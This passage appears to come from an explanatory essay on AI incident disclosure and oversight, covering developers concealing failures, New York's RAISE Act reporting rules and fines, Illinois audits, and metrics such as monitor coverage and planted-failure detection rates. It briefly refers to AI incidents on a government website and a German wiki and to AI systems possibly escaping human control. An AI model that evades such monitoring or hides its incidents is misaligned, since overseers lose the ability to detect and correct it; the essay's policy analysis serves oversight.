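A failure can damage a developer's reputation only if people learn about it. The New South Wales government learned of the June access to its website more than three months later. Fortune reports that OpenAI apparently decided not to disclose the activity on the German wiki, which outside researchers revealed. A developer that expects a failure to stay secret has little reputational reason to prevent it, and may even have a reason to look less closely for problems.

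### Reporting duties and audits

To address secrecy, New York's RAISE Act will require AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027 (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

The $1 million fine is too small by itself to deter a company that badly wants to hide an incident. It is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any developer the law covers, and OpenAI's wider review costs as much in two days. If hiding an incident protected $5 billion of a company's value, the fine would not deter it even if regulators were certain to find out. The law may work better by making concealment a scandal, since employees, investors and customers might forgive an accident more readily than an illegal attempt to hide one.

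The 72-hour limit also gives developers a reason to pay for monitoring, if regulators are strict about what a developer should have noticed. If the 72 hours start only when the developer discovers an incident, a company with weak monitoring could avoid reporting many incidents because it would not discover them.

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, whether or not there has been an incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the state's law as the first to do so. In the Danish tax experiment, audits changed what people declared only where nobody else reported the income. Developers are in a similar position to those taxpayers, because outsiders can't see how much of their computing they monitor or how many alerts their staff dismiss.

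Cotra warns that the audits may come before there is much to audit, because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that somebody could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor could easily confirm that a developer followed its own procedures without learning whether those procedures work. But an auditor could already check simpler facts, such as what share of runs a monitor covers, how long staff take to respond to alerts, and how many planted failures the monitor catches. That last figure would supply the missing d in the 3 ÷ (n × d) rule.
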